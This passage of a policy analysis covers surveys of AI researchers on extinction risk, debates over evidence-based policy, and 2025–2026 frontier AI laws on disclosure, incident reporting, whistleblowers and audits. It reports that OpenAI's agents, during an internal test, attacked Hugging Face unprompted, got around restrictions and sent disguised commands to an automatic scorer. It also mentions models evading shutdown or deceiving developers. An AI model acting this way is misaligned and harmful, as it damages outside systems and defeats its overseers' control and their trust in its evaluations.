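The survey's response rate was 10%, so the people who didn't respond could in principle reverse the result. Of those who responded, 51% gave a 10% chance or more. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, to 95%, if all of them would have.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the 2023 survey, says the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as the whole group, 5%.

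That last finding makes it very unlikely that worried activists produced the headline figure, but it also weakens the figure as expert opinion. Some of these respondents chose the option "I can't remember thinking about this", and expertise in a field such as computer vision doesn't make someone much of an authority on a question they have never considered.

Some researchers decline to take part because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll, which is weak evidence, suggested that these researchers might make up a tenth of non-respondents. If so, and if all of them would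 have answered zero while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 51% would drop only to about 46%.

More importantly, the latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI research, covers this group. Its website lists 1,171 employees who signed but does not show how many of their colleagues saw the statement and decided not to sign.

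Interviews have the same limitation. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Palisade Research that the chance of human extinction was about 50%, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

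### What do researchers agree on?

AI scientists agree most about the need for research. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more work on AI safety, and Grace and colleagues had found broad agreement on this a year earlier. The signers of the joint statements can fairly claim that most of the field agrees that the danger deserves study.

Still, extreme risks are not most researchers' main concern. Portfolio reports that 83% of the respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% in a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

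Researchers disagree about timing, and their answers also change with the wording of the question. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can do the tasks that make up a job, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such wording effects as a general weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk of over-representing people who are optimistic about the field.

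AI scientists are most evenly divided over what to do. AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of development for the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a *much* slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Perhaps a third of the field therefore supported the signers' requests for a slowdown at that time.

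When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to explain their answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. This suggests that the division over pace isn't mainly about whether speed is dangerous. Presumably many of those who want to go faster think the benefits are worth the risk, and no survey of AI researchers can settle how to weigh cured diseases against a small chance of catastrophe.

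### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but thinks their warnings about extinction are badly premature. His main argument is that a language model's errors accumulate, because it writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, then an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of staying on course. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000, so long plans would nearly always fail.

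LeCun also thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn how the world works. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a different design, in which a system predicts the consequences of possible actions and chooses actions that satisfy objectives people have built in. If he is right, dangerous AI will come from machines nobody has built yet, and regulators writing rules for language models may be regulating the wrong systems.

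The formula is correct, but its assumptions no longer fit how people use these models. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries again can recover from its mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept going for days, which they couldn't have done if every error were permanent. The argument about the physical world has held up better. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that current systems lack important capabilities and that nobody knows how long it will take to develop them. Their case for preparing doesn't depend on language models gaining those capabilities.

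Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, is skeptical about AI-made plagues in particular. He says that making a virus requires the right order, temperature and surroundings, and compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who objects that scientific claims "require falsifiability" and that predictions of doom are not falsifiable.

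Khlaaf's objection is strong against a bare number. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Only extinction could show that his estimate was too low, and ten years without it wouldn't show that the estimate was too high. The objection is much weaker against the individual steps in the signers' argument, because researchers can test whether a model copies itself or hides an ability. They could also test the claim that AI agents wouldn't attack a stranger's computers unless someone told them to, which turned out to be wrong in July.

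### Would society have time to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but argue that the change will probably take decades. A new method may appear in months, but a hospital or bank must change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators before relying on it. People will see many failures along the way and can respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI systems through ordinary means, such as monitoring them and limiting what they can access, without a guarantee that every model would behave safely on its own.

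They prefer policies that build *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who may build powerful models. For example, a model asked to write an email can't easily distinguish marketing from a scam, so requiring it to refuse scams will often fail, while an email filter works no matter who or what wrote the message. Restrictions could also leave a few companies in control of the technology. A mistake at one of them would then affect everybody, and fewer outsiders would have the tools to find flaws.

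The July attack gave their case some support. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted its part, so the victim's own defences mattered a great deal. The signers want resilience too, and the second Singapore Consensus devotes a part to it.

But the claim that adoption is slow applies poorly to the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders during an internal test, before any hospital or bank had a chance to adopt them. Resilience also has limits when a loss is permanent. A society that has lost control of its institutions can't restore them the way a company restores files from a backup. Slow adoption also may not last under competition. David Krueger, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, told the L.A. Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are already delegating decisions to AI, including "who to kill in a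 war".

### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Some critics think the signers worry about the wrong things. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI war machines while technology executives get rich. It is reasonable to suspect the motives of company heads who make these warnings. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged the same suspicion of herself in her interview with Palisade, because a laboratory pays her salary.

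Bengio and colleagues had already argued that addressing present harms and anticipating new ones "is not a question of either/or". That accurately describes what researchers believe, since many respondents to the AI Impacts survey were worried about deepfakes and also gave extinction a 10% chance.

Work on extreme risks and work on present harms can still compete for time and money. A regulator with 50 inspectors can't assign all of them to both hiring software and self-replication. The *Science* paper proposes spending a third of research budgets on safety and ethical use together, with no minimum for either, so a company could spend nearly all of that third on distant dangers. The Beijing red lines include nothing on discrimination or surveillance. Critics have a point that texts devoted to extreme risks leave others to raise present harms, even when the signers care about both.

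The two groups could cooperate most easily on military AI. Krueger's concern about machines choosing whom to kill also applies to harm that is already happening, and requiring a person to make such decisions would address both groups' concerns.

### What did the July attack change?

AI Impacts and the forecasting panel collected all their answers before the attack, and several prominent people have changed their views since. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that slowing down hadn't made much sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, but that the situation was now "totally different" (Business Standard, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

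Hinton changed his timescale more than his probability. In late 2024, he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20% over thirty years. In September 2026, he told the BBC that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

How much the attack should change a researcher's estimate of the risk depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a researcher had put the chance of AI agents ever attacking outsiders unprompted at 20%, and the chance of such behaviour, if it occurred, eventually leading to catastrophe at 5%. These invented figures multiply to 1%. The attack raised the first figure to 100%, so the total rises to 5% if the second figure stays the same. A researcher who had always expected agents to misbehave, but who trusts people to stop them, has much less reason to update, and OpenAI did stop the agents, although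 late.

The only poll of researchers since then is weak. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the result is compatible with no change since December 2024 and doesn't show that ordinary researchers' views shifted as much as Amodei's.

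Amodei also made a forecast that people can check. He warned that without sufficient safeguards, AI could within six to twelve months be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. If the best systems are nowhere near this ability when that period ends in September 2027, he will have overestimated the speed of progress. The forecast only partly meets Khlaaf's demand, because Amodei said that AI "could" reach this ability, not that it would.

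### The dispute over evidence

Disagreement this wide among scientists can seem like a reason to wait for better evidence. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made this argument in an essay called *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Researchers with no such stake have also argued for evidence-based policy. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy instead of hype, but they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence.

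*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to the wider movement for evidence-based AI policy, arguing that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the relevant information and decide what to publish. Researchers can count biased hiring decisions more easily than they can measure a slow loss of human influence, and they have no past cases to study for an unprecedented danger. A government that waits for the strongest evidence will therefore tend to act on the risks that are easiest to measure.

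They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is a useful warning about motives, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. By the mid-1960s, doctors had strong evidence from large studies that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has similar evidence that AI could cause human extinction. AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that several of their leaders describe the danger in public. The better parallel is the companies' control over information, which OpenAI largely kept even when it invited outsiders to investigate the July attack.

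What counts as evidence is also in dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which scholars wrote at the governor's request, argues that evidence should include modelling and scientific reasoning as well as harm that has already happened. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. Physicists could calculate the explosion from well-tested theory, but the theory of how a goal-directed AI system would behave is far less developed. Reasoning about loss of control therefore deserves some weight, but less than the physicists' calculation.

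The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, identified two ways to ease the evidence dilemma: automatic triggers, and a requirement that developers provide evidence of safety before release. The *Science* paper also proposes both. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper all contributed to the report, which Bengio chaired, so people on different sides of the policy dispute could evidently work together on one account of the evidence.

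### Rules that produce evidence

They also largely agree about what to do first. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell set out 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks, and Bommasani and colleagues want companies to disclose more and outside researchers to have legal protection. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Dawn Song, who co-wrote Bengio's *Science* paper, joined Narayanan and Bommasani in a 2024 proposal for evidence-based policy.

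Waiting for better evidence is a poor reason to oppose rules like these, because without them much of the evidence will never reach the public. Incident reports are as useful to sceptics who expect them to show nothing alarming as to people who expect catastrophe. Such rules do have drawbacks, including the staff time they take and the risk of exposing trade secrets, but a government can repeal them fairly easily if they prove unnecessary. Some governments have since passed disclosure laws.

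Scientists disagree about what governments should do before the evidence is in. Suppose a test shows that a new model can shut down a simulated power grid, but no AI system has ever attacked a real one. Bengio and colleagues would have the developer prove that the risk is acceptable before going further. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably rather protect the grid. They and Bommasani would also want to know the *marginal* risk, how much the model adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools.

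Waiting for better evidence is risky because protecting power grids takes years, and the model could be released within weeks. But if the government acts now and the simulation was unrealistic, a developer might spend months proving that a harmless model is safe while hospitals and small companies wait for a useful product. More disclosure would show how realistic the simulation was, but the government would still have to decide which mistake to risk in the meantime. The two sides could reduce their disagreement by stating in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, a sceptic might agree to support a temporary halt if several independent laboratories found that a model could evade shutdown outside a staged test, and a signer might agree to drop a restriction if two years of mandatory reports revealed no serious problems.

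## Which recommended reporting and oversight measures became law?

Governments have adopted the scientists' disclosure recommendations more widely than any of their others. By October 2026 the European Union, California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and China all required AI developers to give officials some information about their models. These rules usually require far less information, and much later, than Bengio and colleagues asked for in their 2024 *Science* paper. The US federal government already had a reporting requirement when that paper came out, but has since dropped it.

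### The American duty that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department on any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to describe the training, how they protected the model's files from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

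Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 11.6 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the reports would have covered roughly the clusters that could train a model using that much computation within weeks.

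Officials could have checked a developer's report on a training run against the reports on computing clusters. This was close to the monitoring of supercomputers that Bengio and colleagues wanted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and none of the laws described below restores the cluster reports. Those laws cover developers based on the computing power they use, but rely on the developers to measure it.

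### The laws in outline

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the broadest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore them.

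A code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to comply. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show the Commission in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The next law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report certain incidents and protect some whistleblowers. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", with a threshold far below human extinction of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion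 of property damage, from a single incident.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's law and a register of large developers, but no whistleblower protection or audits.

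Illinois borrowed from both states' laws and added yearly outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a safety framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. That seems right for what developers publish, since they wouldn't write a different safety framework for each state.

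South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced systems, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

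In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator must be satisfied before the service launches. The filing mostly concerns what the service tells users. The national standard for the filing lists 31 risks, many of them types of forbidden or discriminatory content, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A separate AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is voluntary.

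Britain has no frontier AI law. Companies voluntarily give UK AISI, one of the most capable testing institutes, early access to their models.

The table shows the rules that governments had adopted by October 2026, including those in New York and Illinois that take effect later. It leaves out general laws, such as employment laws, except where noted.

| Measure | EU | California | New York | Illinois | US federal | South Korea | China | UK |
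|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with a specialist AI body | Binding | Absent | Binding | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Registration or notification | Binding | Absent | Binding (companies only) | Binding (companies only) | Absent since January 2025 | Absent | Binding (public services) | Absent |
| Safety framework or risk report | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
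| Incident reports | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding (response system) | Binding (general cybersecurity rules) | Absent |
| Whistleblower protection | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Outside audits or tests | Voluntary (code) | Voluntary | Absent | Binding | Voluntary | Absent | Binding (mostly content) | Voluntary |
| Monitoring of computing power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent since January 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

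The table would mark both a one-page form and an inspection of a model's inner workings as "binding", so it makes the laws look more similar to each other, and closer to the scientists' requests, than they are.

### Which models do the laws catch?

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is well above the EU's threshold and well below the one in the American states and South Korea.

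Bengio and colleagues wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, so a high threshold fits their proposal. But the threshold is fixed, and they estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, in about two and a half years developers could match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today with a tenth as many, and the American state laws would not apply to the new model.

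The California Legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. The European Commission can adjust its threshold itself, which suits a fast-moving technology better.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model above the threshold and sell nothing. It would still have to report critical incidents in California and New York, but it would face no fine for failing to report under the main penalty clauses of either law, which apply only to *large* frontier developers. Legislators wanted to spare small companies the paperwork and probably didn't have this case in mind.

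### A register of companies

The scientists asked developers to register key information about each frontier system and its training data, and to keep that information current from development onwards. New York's register seems similar. From 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

In the statement, however, the New York State Legislature asks only for the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if something important changes, and pays $1,000 for each day it fails to file. An official couldn't learn from the statement how many models the company is training, what data they were trained on or what they can do. Illinois also requires disclosure statements and fees, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

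The EU comes much closer. A developer must notify the Commission about each model within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training is finished. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the training process and data, provide it on request, and publish a summary of the training data. EU officials could therefore get a reasonable picture of which frontier models exist, while New York officials could not.

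### Companies write the rules they must keep

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, its protection against theft and its handling of risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or define which safeguards are good enough. Each company decides that for itself and can be fined for not following its own framework.

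This is a real change from companies' earlier voluntary policies, which they could break without legal consequences. It also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Suppose one company promises that experts will spend 200 hours trying to make each model carry out a cyberattack before release, while another promises "appropriate testing". California's Attorney General could check the first promise against the company's records, but would struggle to show that the second had been broken. A company can weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

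New York's wording is slightly stricter. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A court might treat this difference as meaningful, but a company can meet both requirements with the same text.

Companies must also publish a transparency report for each new model, no later than its release. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement, which can be none. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues warned governments against only requiring companies to report on "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations shortly before deployment". California's report is compulsory, but it otherwise fits that description quite well, because the company chooses the tests and need not report on them before release.

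One requirement in all three states covers more than a model's release. Large developers must send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models. The summaries are confidential, and they matter because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test. In California and New York they are normally due every three months. A company can change to another "reasonable schedule" in California by telling the state, but in New York the office that receives the summaries must agree.

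### One accident, several deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028 a large American developer discovers that agents running on its newest model have escaped from a customer's network and broken into two hospitals, one in Chicago and one in Lyon. Patients at both have suffered serious injuries, and the agents are still active. The company has signed the EU's code of practice. Its deadlines would be:

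- *Tuesday 7 March, 9 a.m.* Because more people could die, the company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, under the California and New York laws. Illinois also sets a 24-hour limit for such emergencies.
- *Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m.* Its report is due at New York's new AI office, which allows 72 hours. Illinois normally allows the same time for reports to its emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), but here the emergency has already brought that deadline forward.
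- *Saturday 11 March.* The code allows five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, which can include hospitals, the limit would be two days.
- *Tuesday 21 March.* California's Office of Emergency Services must have a report within 15 days.

California and New York require developers to report any critical incident involving their frontier models, even if the hospitals are elsewhere.

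The American reports can be short. The California and New York forms must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company need not attach logs or explain the cause. The EU code calls for more: an account of the chain of events and the root cause, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. New York's office can write further rules, including on what companies must disclose after an incident, so it could later require similar detail.

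Now suppose the agents had copied every patient's records and injured nobody. The company might then have nothing to report in California. The law counts four things as a critical safety incident:

1. someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's files, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
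4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits this list poorly. Nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three items. The deception clause is the closest match, but whether it applies is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, and the test was meant to bring out hacking, not deception of the developer, which both support applying the clause. But the disguised commands that investigators examined were aimed at an automatic scorer, and a company could dispute whether the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

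It is therefore unclear whether California must be told when roughly 700 agents break into another company's servers. This is the most serious weakness in the American incident rules, and New York uses the same four definitions. The Venice statement, archived by AGORA, suggested that monitoring after release could include centralised databases of AI incidents. Such databases would be of limited use if they left out near misses, from which aviation regulators learn a great deal.

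Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders generally can't check whether a company has reported an incident. This confidentiality is reasonable because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Officials may share reports with other parts of government and must publish anonymised totals every year.

### Who may speak up?

Employees can act as a check on a company that decides an incident doesn't qualify. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing staff who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter.

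If the dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. No other part of SB 53 expressly puts the burden of proof on the developer. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that the model itself is safe.

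The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in the sales team who finds that someone has altered a test result would have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That law would protect the engineer if the altered result made a published statement false, but it may not protect someone who reports something dangerous that is legal.

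The EU extended its whistleblower directive to the AI Act from August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in some cases people who go to the press. Illinois protects covered employees and also amended its general whistleblower law, according to LegiScan. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though it otherwise follows California's law closely.

### What will the auditors see?

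Illinois is the only one of these jurisdictions that requires frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Starting on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large developer, a company must be audited every year by people who have experience with frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditors must assess whether the company substantially complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are.

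This audit checks the company's conduct, so a company can pass even if its model is dangerous. If a developer promised to run three weak tests, ran them and filed the results on time, an auditor could truthfully report that it had complied. Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access to the model from the start of development, but none of the laws requires that.

The timing also differs from what the Venice signers wanted, which was audits before deployment, with enough access to a developer's "staff, systems and records" to verify its claims. Training a frontier model can take as little as three months, so a company audited yearly could train and release one between audits. Still, an auditor who reads internal records every year might notice that they don't match the company's published account, and previously nobody outside the company had a right to see those records.

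California has taken the opposite approach and regulated the auditors without requiring audits. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly says that it doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. A company's main reason to volunteer is that an audit done to the state's standard can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if someone sues over harm.

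A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, or take on a company in which they have a financial interest likely to impair their judgement. Since the Illinois duty starts a year before California's register is due, the first compulsory audits may come from auditors whom neither list covers.

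SB 813 lets auditors accept a market-rate fee from the company they examine, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditors work the same way, with mixed success. The outside investigation of the July attack shows how hard full independence is to achieve in AI. The investigators took no payment, but their analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model they ran also came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. They could hardly have read so many records without an AI system, and few non-profits could have paid for the computing. A public fund for auditors' computing costs would help.

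The EU goes further than Illinois on model testing. Its code asks developers to have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. This is the closest these laws come to white-box access, but the Commission would use the power when it needs to investigate a problem, long after the early months of training, when Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors to start.

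### Who reads the reports?

Bengio and colleagues wanted public institutions with both expertise and authority, but most of the bodies governments have created have only one of the two. Expertise matters because a report is useful only if the person receiving it can tell whether something is wrong.

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, after giving an initial £100 million to the taskforce it grew from. The institute has the expertise to test models, and the joint statements rely on its findings. But it can't compel a company to hand over a model, and a company that disliked its results could stop cooperating. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also tests models by agreement. The AI Basic Act provides for South Korea's institute, but the power to issue orders belongs to the ministry.

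In California and Illinois, incident reports go to emergency management agencies. These agencies have experience with earthquakes and floods and know how to coordinate a response, but they weren't designed to judge whether an AI company's account of an escaped agent makes sense. New York has done better by creating a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long regulated banks. Large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs, which should let it hire specialists without competing for money from the state's general budget.

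The EU's AI Office is the only specialist body on this list with both strong legal powers and a staff devoted to frontier models. Having those powers does not guarantee that it will use them, and it has had them only since August 2026.

### Fines, and the threat from Washington

The maximum penalties vary widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois set the same amounts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

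New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Even those fines would be small for the biggest developers. But companies that want business customers and government contracts may fear the embarrassment of a lawsuit by a state's Attorney General more than the fine.

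A White House executive order is intended to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one or a court could strike it down. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can both accept a federal incident report in place of their own if the federal rules are at least equivalent, though New York would still get a copy.

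The laws' sponsors don't think disclosure is enough. In September 2026, the lead legislators from all three states called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify, and said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. California's first public totals of critical safety incidents are due from 1 January 2027, and New York's a year later.

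## Which stronger measures were left out or left to companies, and why?

The disclosure laws help officials find out that a model is dangerous, but mostly don't let them stop it. Seven of the requests Bengio and colleagues made in the 2024 *Science* paper would go further by restricting what developers do. By early December 2026, none of the governments discussed so far had adopted any of the seven in the form the scientists described.

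| Request | Nearest thing in force | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Developers prove that risk is acceptable | Reports to the AI Office under the EU's code of practice | The company sets the limit, and nobody has to approve the report |
| Licences for exceptionally capable systems | China's filing before a public launch | Mostly about content, and doesn't cover training |
| Powers to halt development and deployment | The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Covers sale and supply, not training |
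| Liability for foreseeable harm | General liability law | Largely untested on attacks by AI agents |
| Security against state-level hackers | General security duties in the EU, and published security plans in US states | No law sets state-level hackers as the standard |
| Rules that tighten at capability milestones | Thresholds of computing power | One fixed step, based on the size of the training run |
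| A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Nothing | No minimum share at all |

### What can the EU do about a dangerous model?

The EU's code comes closest to putting the burden of proof on developers. When a company that has signed the code releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but the company doesn't have to wait for the office to agree. Officials who doubt the report have to find the flaw themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues, which would be stricter than any of these laws.

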